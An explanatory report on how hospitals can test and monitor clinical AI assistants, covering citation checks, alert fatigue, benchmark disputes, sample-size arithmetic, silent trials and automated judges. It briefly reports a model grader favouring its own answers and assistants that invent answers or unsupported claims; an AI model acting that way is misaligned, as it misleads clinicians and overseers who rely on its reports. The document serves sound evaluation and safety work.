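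They did not test whether the references supported the answers. A link to a real paper can make an unsupported claim look supported. Most of the references were recent and came from prominent journals, but that doesn't make them relevant to the patient. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, experts cited less prominent journals than the LLMs did, but their citations were more relevant to the case. Physicians' satisfaction with an answer was only weakly related to the quality of its citations, so a satisfied user may have missed a poor source.

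The audit found an average of 33 references per answer, which would take more than half an hour to open at one minute each. A doctor on a ward might open one or two, so she needs to know which ones to choose. An assistant should therefore attach a link to each important claim, ideally to the exact sentence that supports it. The hospital can then use the app's logs to see how often clinicians open the links. This gives an upper limit on how often they use the links to check claims, since they may open a link without checking the claim.

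The links increasingly lead to sources other than published research. On December 3, OpenEvidence announced a version that also draws on the patient's chart and the hospital's own protocols. Seugling advises clinicians to check what the tool takes from the chart against the chart itself. Clinicians can't tell from a link to a research paper whether the tool used last week's kidney function results.

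Explanations of how an AI reached its answer seem less useful. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to recover the loss, according to Bihorac. But Healthcare Dive reported that the same explanations increased the benefit of a good model. An explanation comes from the same system as the answer, so it can make a wrong answer more persuasive without giving the clinician an independent way to check it.

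### A different check for each question

People defer more to automated answers that are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Making answers easier to check is therefore one way to reduce over-reliance. In the earlier example, in which an uncaught error wastes an hour, a two-minute check saves time on average only if the app is wrong more than 3.3 percent of the time. A five-second check saves time if the app is wrong more than about once in 700 answers. The times in this table are estimates, and the checks are based on reasoning about how each kind of answer goes wrong.

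| Question | Check | Time | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who covers cardiology? | Read the roster line beside the answer | 5 seconds | A swap that nobody recorded |
| Is the drug available? | Call the pharmacy | 2 minutes or more, for two people | Little, if the pharmacist looks at the shelf |
| What dose? | Calculate it a second time from the patient's data | 1 minute | Wrong or outdated patient data |
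| What does the protocol require? | Read the linked paragraph and the lines around it | 1 minute | An exception elsewhere, or a newer version |

**Roster.** The app should show the service, site, role and hours exactly as they appear in the roster, so that the doctor can spot a shift that hasn't started yet. If it shows only the name, she has to open the roster to find the error.

Calling to check the stock of every drug would defeat the purpose of the app, so staff should save calls for the answers most likely to cause unnoticed harm. The date of the stock count helps them choose. Without a call, staff seldom discover that a drug listed as out of stock is actually available, so calling is most useful when the app lists the preferred drug as out of stock and the alternative is clearly worse. A call is also worthwhile when the app lists a drug as in stock but the patient needs a dose within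 the hour.

**Dose.** The second calculation must not rely on the first. A calculator that takes the patient's age, weight and creatinine from the record can catch a dose that the assistant failed to adjust for kidney function. But both calculations can use the same wrong input. Suppose the 82-year-old woman who needs the lower dose of piperacillin-tazobactam had a creatinine of 0.8 yesterday and 1.4 today. If both calculations use yesterday's value, both give a clearance of about 43, just above the cut-off of 40 for the full dose. The check should therefore display the creatinine value and the time of the blood test.

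### Why a warning on every answer stops working

Many apps put the same warning under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." Because the warning never changes, it doesn't help doctors tell which answers are wrong. If 2 percent of answers are wrong, 49 of every 50 warnings appear under a correct answer.

Following the warning every time would take a lot of staff time. The table uses the earlier example of a hospital whose staff receive 2,000 answers a day, 40 of them wrong. It assumes that a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error, and that the red light works as in the earlier invented example.

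| | Check every answer | Check only red lights |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a day | 2,000 | 224 |
| Staff time a day | 67 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Errors found | 40 | 28 |
| Time per error found | 100 minutes | 16 minutes |

No hospital can spare 67 hours a day for this, so clinicians will learn to ignore the line. They may then also ignore a warning that matters, especially if it looks similar. This is alert fatigue, already familiar in hospitals from EHRs. In November, KevinMD advertised a podcast on why doctors ignore "up to 96 percent" of EHR alerts. That figure is the top of a range, not an average, and a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because doctors are often right to dismiss an alert. But they can also dismiss important ones, as the physician and the pharmacist did before Pablo Garcia's overdose.

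General warnings about AI errors can fail even when clinicians read them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians interpreting chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. The clinicians knew that some of the advice was wrong, but they didn't know which advice it was.

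A warning should appear only when the software has detected a particular problem, and it should name that problem. With a warning such as "Stock count is 19 hours old" or "No kidney function on record", the doctor knows what to do next. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, argues that hallucinations blur the distinctions a medical note keeps between what someone observed, inferred and verified. An assistant could label the parts of its answer as observed, inferred or verified, so that a doctor can tell a weight measured today from an assumed one.

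A hospital should count how many warnings turn out to be justified. In the example, halving the share of correct answers that get a red light, from 10 to 5 percent, would raise the share of red lights that are justified from one in eight to more than one in five. It would also save clinicians more than three hours of checking a day without causing them to miss more errors.

### What training can do

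Training teaches clinicians that assistants make mistakes, but not which answers are wrong. Physicians in the Lahore trial had 20 hours of training and still scored lower when given flawed advice. Everyone in the nudge trial had also been trained, and the nudge still raised scores. Giving a 20-hour course to the 1,500 doctors and nurses at Changi would also take 30,000 hours of staff time.

Experience in the subject helps only partly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a mammography experiment in which readers were right about 80 percent of the time when a computer's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8 percent of the time and very experienced readers 45.5 percent.

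The effect of a course may also fade as clinicians return to a tool that is usually right and become complacent. A reminder to stay alert can't do much to prevent this if months pass between noticeable mistakes.

Practice in reasoning looks more promising, though the evidence is about learning to diagnose rather than checking an assistant's answers. Bihorac describes a preprint on fourth-year medical students in China. One AI asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, while another gave answers on request. A week after access to the tools ended, 24.6 percent of students who had started with the questioning AI correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4 percent of those who could get answers from the start and 9 percent of those who had no AI. These figures come from a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students.

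A short session on the hospital's own app is probably a better use of time than a long general course. Staff can learn in a few minutes that the app can't account for unrecorded shift swaps, that "available" may mean only "on the formulary", and that they should ask for a diagnosis without suggesting one. They can then practise on real wrong answers from the app, looking for the roster line or blood test that would have exposed each error. Nobody seems to have compared such a session with a general course. The session would need repeating after major updates, because staff who have learned an old version's faults may look for errors in the wrong place.

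## Testing an assistant before clinicians use it

Clinicians miss many errors even when the app helps them check, so a hospital needs to know how often an assistant is wrong before staff start using it. Published scores are a poor guide to its error rate. Two large 2026 comparisons of general models and specialised medical tools produced opposite results on which gives clinicians better answers.

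### Two comparisons with opposite winners

In June, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported in *Nature Medicine* that general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted the same month, put OpenEvidence ahead on a set of questions called Real-POCQi.

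| | NYU Langone | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Exam and benchmark questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
| Real questions | 100 that physicians had asked a general model at NYU | 620 that physicians had asked OpenEvidence |
| Physicians who graded | 12, from one institution | 149, in 36 states, matched to the question's specialty |
| Method for real questions | Score each answer separately | Compare two answers side by side |
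| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

MedQA consists of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Gemini scored 97.4 percent on it, OpenEvidence 89.6 and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4, according to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a post by iatroX, which offers a rival tool. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, and a panel of three AI models graded the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models learn the answers to such public questions in training, Spichak reports. The NYU team then added the 100 real questions. Three physicians graded each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again did better.

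OpenEvidence alleged "irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked the journal to retract the study. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had wanted access to its software for their own competing product and that the study appeared after the company refused. UpToDate criticised the small sample, which outsiders could not reproduce, and the lack of a rigorous standard for correct answers. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required. He did not address the claim about the competing product and declined to comment further.

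The objection about training data is sound for MedQA and HealthBench but doesn't explain the result on the real questions. UpToDate's objection is stronger, because the team released its grading rubric and some sample questions but not the full set of questions. In September, OpenEvidence itself announced the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). An exam on which the leading tools score close to 100 percent no longer helps a hospital choose between them.

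Feng and colleagues measured success by the "win difference", the number of comparisons a system won minus the number it lost, divided by the total. For accuracy, the win difference was 24.7 percent for OpenEvidence, close to zero for Claude and Gemini, and −21.1 percent for GPT-5.5. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer in roughly 41 percent of its comparisons and the other answer in about 17 percent, and rated the rest about equal. These figures don't give an error rate, because the better of two answers can still be wrong.

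OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers works for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2 percent completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, and the tool's lead was smaller among those who didn't. Answer length also mattered, since every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can check them.

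In each study, the winning type of tool was the one whose users had supplied the real questions. That may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the studies also disagreed on HealthBench, a question set that both took from OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models. On HealthBench, the general models won when AI models graded the answers, and OpenEvidence won when physicians compared them. The studies also used different versions of most of the products. In a third comparison, Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians who expressed a preference chose the company's own DoxGPT more than twice as often as its rivals.

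None of these comparisons involved a hospital's call roster, drug stock or protocols. A hospital that chooses the top-scoring app still won't know whether it will name the right on-call cardiologist.

### Collecting the questions

A hospital therefore has to write its own test, and the best questions to include are those staff already ask. The switchboard gets calls about who is on duty, and the pharmacy gets calls about stock and doses. The intranet's search log shows how people phrase questions about protocols. An observer could collect several hundred questions in a few weeks.

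Developers can make up test questions more easily than they can obtain real ones from staff. Enda and colleagues tested the Hokkaido platform with their own questions and left out records of staff use, so their study fell outside the scope of ethics review. A hospital that uses real questions should remove patients' details and find out early whether it needs approval.

It should otherwise leave the wording alone, because staff will send the app typing errors, ward shorthand and follow-up questions such as "and overnight?" Feng and colleagues excluded follow-up questions and had a language model lightly rewrite the rest to protect privacy, which may also have tidied up typing errors and shorthand.

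The next step is to sort the questions by type and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. A pharmacist and a ward doctor can rate the harm separately, before seeing the assistant's answers. Sorting matters because some important questions are rare. Only 2 of the 50 common questions the Paris pharmacists collected were about availability. At that rate, a hospital would need 7,500 questions to get 300 about availability. It should therefore set a target number for each type instead of taking questions as they come.

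### Fixing the right answer

The right answers to questions about rosters and stock change over time, so someone has to look up each answer in the source system in the same minute that the question goes to the assistant, and save a copy. If the tester checks the roster the next morning, a shift swap made after the question was asked could make a correct answer look wrong or hide an error.

For a sample of questions, testers can usefully record a second answer from outside the computer, by ringing the number to see who picks up or asking a pharmacist to look at the shelf. If the app's answer matches the roster but not the person on the phone, the fault is probably in the roster. If it matches neither, the fault is probably in the app, which is the only one of the two that the vendor can fix.

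Questions from daily work will include few of the situations in which assistants are known to fail, so the hospital has to add them.

| Addition | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | "Who's first call for hearts tonight?" | The same as for "cardiology" |
| Misspelling and abbreviation | "pip taz in stok?" | The same as for the full drug name |
| Shift boundary | "Who covers cardiology today?" at 00:30 | The doctor on duty now, with the hours |
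| Drug in shortage | A drug that ran out an hour ago | None in stock, with the time of the count |
| Superseded protocol | A dose that the latest revision changed | The new dose only |
| Missing fact | A dose for a patient whose kidney function is unknown | A request for the kidney function |
| No answer | A dialysis patient, when the sepsis protocol doesn't mention dialysis | A statement that the protocol doesn't cover this, and a number to call |

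The hospital should report results for the added hard cases separately from those for ordinary questions, because a combined error rate will be higher than the rate in everyday use.

The hospital should also keep its test questions secret from the vendor. If the vendor fixes an error that the test found, asking the same question again shows only whether that fix worked. The hospital needs new questions of the same type to tell whether the tool has improved.

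### Who marks the answers

A program can grade answers about the roster by comparing the name and hours with the saved entry. Answers about doses and protocols need a person who will notice a missing exception, but a hospital with a thousand answers to grade may be tempted to use a language model instead.

Feng and colleagues tested that shortcut by giving three models the same pairs of answers the physicians had seen. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one reverses the other. Gemini's rankings had an average tau of 0.467 with the physicians', Claude's had 0.267, and GPT-5.5's had −0.2, partly because GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. A jury of models scored −0.067, which means its rankings had practically no relation to the physicians'. However, the models usually agreed with physicians about which system was best. *The Judge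 Is Not Impartial* (2026) has since used all 620 questions to study how eight models judge their own and each other's answers.

Spotting a wrong dose when the correct one is supplied is easier than ranking four good systems, so a model may be better at marking a hospital's test than at ranking systems. The hospital can check by having two pharmacists mark a hundred of the same answers and comparing their marks with the model's. Until then, people should mark every answer that could seriously harm a patient.

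### Asking each question more than once

A language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model got credit only for being right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent.

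A hospital shouldn't expect exactly that drop, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved interpreting images. But consistency can be far worse in clinical work. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues gave AI agents tasks in a simulated EHR, such as reviewing a patient's cholesterol results and ordering a statin, and ran each task three times. GPT-5.5, since superseded, succeeded in 46.3 percent of runs. It completed 57.4 percent of the tasks at least once but only 28 percent all three times. It had mixed results on the other 29 percent, so passing a single test of those tasks would have been a matter of luck.

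Repeating each question also helps to locate the cause of errors. Suppose two assistants are both right 97 percent of the time. One always fails the same 3 questions in 100, probably because of a particular document or rule that someone can correct, as with Peach and empagliflozin. The other has a 3 percent chance of failing any question, so it will answer only about 89 percent of them correctly four times in a row, and no single correction will help.

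Each repetition should start in a new chat, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer, and should use the same settings staff will have. Feng and colleagues set the general models to vary their answers as little as possible, which makes a study easier to reproduce but could hide inconsistency clinicians would meet. Testing different wordings matters as much as repeating the question. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about patients' records, lists consistent answers to reworded questions among the conditions for clinical use.

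### How many questions are enough

Suppose an assistant answers every test question correctly. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a short test can miss rare errors. If the true rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

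(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an assistant answers all 300 test questions correctly, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the assistant's error rate is no higher than 1 percent. If the test has only 30 questions, a perfect score shows with the same confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 10 percent.

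Each type of question needs its own 300 test questions to exclude an error rate above 1 percent. If a test has 75 questions each on rosters, stock, doses and protocols, and the assistant answers all of them correctly, the hospital can exclude an overall error rate above 1 percent. For rosters alone, it can exclude only rates above 4 percent. A full test of the four types therefore takes 1,200 questions, or about 100 hours of work if it takes five minutes to ask each question, look up the answer and mark the response.

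Good assistants often fail a test that requires a perfect score. An assistant that is wrong once in 500 answers has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 300 questions without an error. A longer test that allows a few errors gives the same assurance and fails fewer good assistants.

| Errors allowed | Questions needed to exclude an error rate above 1% | Chance that a tool with a true error rate of 0.2% passes |
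|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 55% |
| 1 | 475 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 87% |
| 3 | 775 | 93% |

The hospital must choose a row of the table before it starts testing. If it begins with 300 questions and adds more each time the assistant makes an error, a bad tool gets several chances to pass.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, and many are not. A hundred questions still count as a hundred if a tester words each one three ways or repeats each one three times. Three hundred questions about drug stock asked on one morning all depend on the same copy of the data, so they can't reveal a connection that fails every weekend. Spreading the questions over several weeks, many drugs and many departments makes the result more trustworthy.

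Even a 1 percent error rate may be too high, since it would mean 20 wrong answers a day in the hospital whose staff receive 2,000. To rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, a hospital would have to mark 3,000 answers of one type and find no errors, which few have time to do. The Oxford antibiotic chatbot's test had only 66 questions written by people. Testing alone can't give a hospital enough assurance about dangerous doses, so the design also needs safeguards, such as taking the dose from a checked database.

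### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on real questions as they arise, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its answers. This exposes faults that a prepared test can't, such as a roster connection that drops at night.

The best-known example involved a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney is caused by a blockage. *The silent trial* reports that the model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. This drop did not worsen any patient's care. The developers found that the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed since they built the model. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

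A hospital can't copy this method exactly for an app that answers questions, because people will stop typing questions if the app never replies. Instead, someone can pass the assistant the questions that reach the switchboard and pharmacy. The assistant answers in the background while the operator or pharmacist answers the caller as usual, and a tester compares both replies with the source system. Alternatively, clinicians can make their own decision before asking the tool, the approach Peach's developers used.

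If the switchboard gets 20 questions a night about who is on call, collecting 300 takes 15 nights. The trial should run longer unless that period includes a weekend, the start of a new monthly roster and a day when trainee doctors change posts. The hospital also needs a rule that a tester who notices that a caller has received a dangerous answer should tell the ward at once, even though this breaks the trial's silence.

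There is little official guidance on any of this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, concludes that silent trials are not yet standardised.

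A hospital should ask what a vendor means by a silent or "shadow" trial, because the term can refer to a test on past records. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* describes a "shadow-mode" evaluation that used past records from 493 admissions. The model's antibiotic choices fitted a set of prescribing rules better than the clinicians' choices did, but a test on past records can't show whether the tool receives the right data in live use, including overnight.

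*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British team first ran an AI system without showing radiologists its output. The team used the findings to adjust the system's settings and to prepare the safety case for DCB0160, the National Health Service standard for managing clinical risk when an organisation in England introduces health software.

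### Clinicians facing planted errors

A silent trial measures the assistant's errors but not what clinicians do with them. In the Kenyan clinics, 67 of 115 potentially harmful suggestions appeared, at least in part, in the final notes. A hospital can safely measure how clinicians handle errors by running a simulation with invented patients and some deliberately wrong answers.

The best errors to plant are those found in the silent trial, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Each question should have a correct and an incorrect answer from the assistant, with different clinicians seeing each. A third group should answer the same questions using the phone and intranet, as staff do now. The Lahore trial had no such group. The London simulation of Ask Eolas had one but, judging by the vendor's account, did not include planted errors.

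Participants should use their own phones and face some interruptions. The organisers should tell them beforehand that the app can be wrong, and show them afterwards which answers were false so that nobody uses a wrong dose on the ward.

Most of the app's answers should be right, since clinicians who see an error in every second answer will soon start checking everything. With so few errors, measuring how often clinicians catch them takes a lot of clinician time. If 30 clinicians each answer 20 questions and see one planted error, the simulation includes only 30 errors. If they catch 15, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

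The result can then be combined with the assistant's error rate. Let *e* be the share of its answers that are wrong and *d* the share of those that clinicians catch. Let *a* be the share of right answers after which clinicians still do the wrong thing, for example because they misread the answer or don't believe it. If catching an error leads to the right action, the share of questions that end in a wrong action is:

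*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *a*

In a hypothetical example, the assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, clinicians catch 40 percent of those errors, and they mishandle 1 percent of its correct answers. About 2.2 percent of questions then end in a wrong action. If clinicians using the phone and intranet instead take the wrong action on 3 percent of questions, the assistant is an improvement.

But participants in a simulation know they are being watched, and they haven't yet had months of good answers. If the catch rate later falls to 10 percent, the share of wrong actions rises to about 2.8 percent and most of the benefit disappears. A hospital should do this calculation with a pessimistic catch rate before it decides to launch. It should also calculate each kind of error separately, because a missed penicillin allergy can do much more harm than a misdirected phone call.

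### The first trial in real care

If the assistant passes, the next step is a small trial on one or two wards, in which clinicians see its answers and can still use their usual sources. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, lists what researchers should report from early trials of AI systems that support clinical decisions, including who used the tool and how, how far users followed its recommendations, what errors and harms occurred, and how the tool changed during the study.

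TRIPOD-LLM, a more recent checklist, covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in healthcare. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) includes a completed copy. The checklist's items include whether the developers kept the test data separate, whether the chosen measures matter for the task, and how well automatic scores agree with human judgment. The checklist also required disclosure that the study had not been registered in advance.

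Both documents are about reporting, and neither sets a pass mark. A hospital that doesn't plan to publish can still use them as a list of questions for vendors. If a vendor can't say which version it tested, or on whose questions, the hospital has little reason to rely on the results. Feng and colleagues, for example, could identify the version of OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, and *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* notes that continuous updates make it hard to compare studies of the tool or apply their results later.

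### What should block a launch

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and lists what its developers must still do before anyone uses it in the field. They consider the lack of a study with nurse-midwives the most important gap. Language models produced all of the quality and safety scores, and clinicians had not yet reviewed the answers marked as dangerous. The developers had tested the assistant only in English, although its users speak Swahili, and had measured its speed on a single expensive tablet, not on the cheaper devices that clinics would probably have.

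A hospital should write a similar list before testing begins, because people may have reasons to excuse a bad result once they have seen it. The conditions below are based on the errors described so far, and each hospital would have to set its own limits.

| Finding | What has to happen before launch |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer could have caused serious harm | The developers find and correct the cause, and the tool passes new questions of that type |
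| The upper bound on errors exceeds the limit for a type of question | The hospital turns that type off or completes a larger test |
| The app shows copied roster or stock data without a date | The app shows the date and abstains when the copy is too old |
| The assistant invents answers to questions that the sources don't cover | It reliably declines new questions of this kind |
| Clinicians with the assistant make more serious errors than clinicians without it | The developers redesign the screen or the answers, and the hospital repeats the simulation |
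| The vendor can change the model without telling the hospital | The contract requires notice and time to repeat the test |

Most of these findings need not delay the whole app. If protocol search passes and stock lookup fails, the hospital can launch protocol search and have the app reply to stock questions with the pharmacy's phone number. The hospital then has to test that the app declines stock questions, including misspelt ones.

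The last condition may be the hardest to obtain, since vendors update their products often and may serve many hospitals from one system. Without it, the test results apply only to a version that staff may never use. The hospital can rerun a shorter set of questions, chosen from those where a wrong answer is most likely to cause harm, within a day of each update. But even if the assistant answered 50 such questions without error, the result would rule out only error rates above 6 percent. The hospital would also have to keep checking the answers after launch.

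## Monitoring an assistant in daily use

An assistant that passed its tests in March can behave differently by June. The vendor may have replaced the model. Someone may have uploaded the revised sepsis protocol without removing the old one. An update to the pharmacy software may have renamed a field, so that stock queries now return nothing. The app looks the same after all of these changes, so clinicians have no reason to suspect them.

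The requests users make also change. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, December 2025) describes an assistant inside the EHR at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a Brussels hospital. Senior physicians tried it for a month before the hospital opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. The share of conversations in which users looked up a specific fact then rose from 29 to 37 percent, and the share in which they drafted notes from 15 to 21 percent.

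A shift like this can raise the overall error rate even if no type of answer has become less accurate. In the earlier invented example, the app gets 2 percent of protocol questions and 30 percent of roster questions wrong. If roster questions grow from 10 to 20 percent of all questions, the overall error rate rises from 4.8 to 7.6 percent.

Users may also check an assistant's output less as they get used to it. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, which reports on the first months of Stanford's ChatEHR. They recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. If users open them less often while the error rate stays the same, more errors are probably getting past clinicians.

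### What ratings miss

The cheapest way to monitor an assistant is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, as many apps do. In the Brussels pilot, 28 physicians rated only 47 of 815 answers (5.8 percent). Over the next five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with the assistant and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1 percent of its answers.

Physicians in the pilot gave 22 negative ratings, or 27 per 1,000 answers. In routine use there were 100, or about 5 per 1,000 if each of the 20,225 messages that the hospital counted had one answer. But negative ratings rose slightly as a share of all ratings, from 47 to 53 percent, so the rate probably fell because people rated answers less often. The physicians in the pilot were volunteers who knew that the hospital was studying them, and Griot and colleagues suggest that this had inflated their feedback. A manager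 who tracked only negative ratings per 1,000 answers would have mistaken the drop for a fivefold improvement in the assistant.

Ratings can mislead a monitoring program that counts them without reading the comments. One physician gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had misreported an operation on the patient's eye muscles.

The comments were more useful than the scores. One physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports, and the team traced a missing result to incorrectly indexed pathology data. A hospital should therefore keep the rating buttons and read every comment, but it shouldn't use the ratings to estimate an error rate, because users can rate only the errors they notice, and they notice few false "no" answers about drug stock.

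At Stanford, about 5 percent of ChatEHR's users gave feedback. They approved of 73 percent of the summaries of patients' histories that they rated, but an automated check flagged two or more unsupported claims in half of the summaries sampled. Either the users missed many errors or the check raised many false alarms.

### Models that check other models

An automated judge is a language model that checks another model's answers. Usually, software splits the answer into short pieces or single claims and searches the patient's record for related passages. The judge then decides whether those passages support each claim. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues applied this method to a tenth of the sessions from September to December 2025, which included 719 summaries. The judge found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it.

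Duke University's health system tested how far such figures can be trusted. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues describe an assistant that searches patients' records and links each claim to its source. In just over three months, 213 users sent it 6,641 queries and rated 4.2 percent of the answers. The team ran its judge, GPT-4.1, on 70 answers to tasks that senior physicians had written for the trial, not on these live queries. The judge flagged 51 claims in those 70 answers.

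People then checked every claim in five of the answers.

| | Claims | What the human reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted the claim | 170 | The record supported all 170 |
| Judge flagged the claim | 17 | The record supported 11 |

Nearly two-thirds of the flags were false alarms. In several cases the judge overlooked a passage that Scout had cited correctly, and in others it flagged a fair paraphrase as an error. Two of the remaining six claims were true but lacked a proper citation. The real errors included outdated findings that newer notes contradicted.

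The judge agreed with the reviewers on 176 of 187 claims (94 percent), but most of its flags were false because real errors were rare. Stanford's average of 2.33 may be too high for the same reason, though Stanford used a different model as its judge.

A judge like Duke's is still useful as a filter. A reviewer who read only the 17 flagged claims would have found all six problems and skipped 170 claims. But the sample is too small to show that the judge rarely misses an error. By the 3/*n* rule, even with no errors among the 170 accepted claims, the true error rate among accepted claims could be as high as about 1.8 percent. At that rate the judge would miss three errors for every six it found.

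Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a Mount Sinai preprint posted at the end of August 2026. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied a tool in the Epic EHR that summarises hospital patients' records, using 706 summaries from seven hospitals. They built an automated detector that splits each summary into small units of content. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95 percent of 295 units. The detector then flagged 11.79 percent of the 40,452 units in the other 671 summaries.

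The 12 percent is thus a share of statements, not of patients or summaries. Each summary has about 60 statements, so an average of seven are flagged, and the share of summaries with at least one flag is probably far higher than 12 percent. But a flag does not prove that a statement is fabricated, although Yesil Science treats it as if it does. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine statements. If all nine were false alarms and the detector also flagged 12 percent of the statements in that comparison, about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Yesil Science gives no breakdown by severity, and the 12 percent counts a slightly wrong date the same as an invented allergy.

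The preprint also reports that the tool drew on an average of only 5.8 percent of a patient's notes. Many of the unused notes were no doubt repetitive, but a judge that starts from the claims in a summary can't detect an important fact that the summary left out. When the tool summarised the same record twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 38 percent of 385 pairs. A reviewer who regenerates a summary to check it may therefore be checking a different text from the one the doctor read.

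Language models judge answers better when people first decide what a good answer must contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians listed the key facts for a set of inpatient cases, and a jury of language models assessed discharge summaries against them. The jury's agreement with the majority vote of seven physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 81 percent. (Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 100 percent for perfect agreement.) A single physician's agreement with the panel was 67 percent. A list of key facts also lets the jury look for omissions. A hospital can write such lists for a fixed set of test questions, though not for each of 2,000 questions a day.

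### Four routine checks

The hospitals in Brussels and at Stanford and Duke each use some of the checks in this table. The full combination is based on reasoning about how assistants fail, and nobody appears to have tested it.

| Check | How often | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mark a random sample of answers of each type | Weekly | Gradual decline, including omissions | Rare errors, and sudden faults until the next audit |
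| A program compares roster and stock answers with the source system | Hourly | Broken connections and stale copies | Errors in the source system itself |
| The hospital reruns a fixed set of questions | After every change, and monthly | Answers that a change has broken | Problems with kinds of question that aren't in the set |
| Staff report incidents | At any time | Rare and serious errors | Anything that nobody notices |

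Each hour, a program queries the assistant about who is covering each of, say, 20 services and whether the pharmacy has each of 20 drugs in stock. In the same minute, it looks up the answers in the source systems and compares them. It should query those systems directly, because the assistant's answers would match its own copy of the data even if that copy were out of date. If a nurse takes a vial between the two lookups, the program can find a false mismatch, so it should repeat the comparison a minute later before alerting anyone.

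This gives 960 comparisons a day without any human marking. A comparison at one in the morning would expose an app that looks up the wrong date after midnight, which an auditor might not notice for weeks. The program should vary its wording and include ward shorthand, or it will test only the phrasing that works. It can't detect when two doctors have swapped shifts without recording it, so the switchboard can ring a few of the named doctors each week and ask whether they are on duty.

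The hospital should rerun its fixed set of test questions whenever there is a new model, a new protocol or a change to the pharmacy software. It should also rerun the set every month to catch changes that nobody announced. Each time, it should compare the answers with those from the previous run question by question, because a total score can hide new errors. For example, if an assistant gets 6 of 300 questions wrong both before and after an update, but five of the later errors are new, the update has broken five answers that used to be right.

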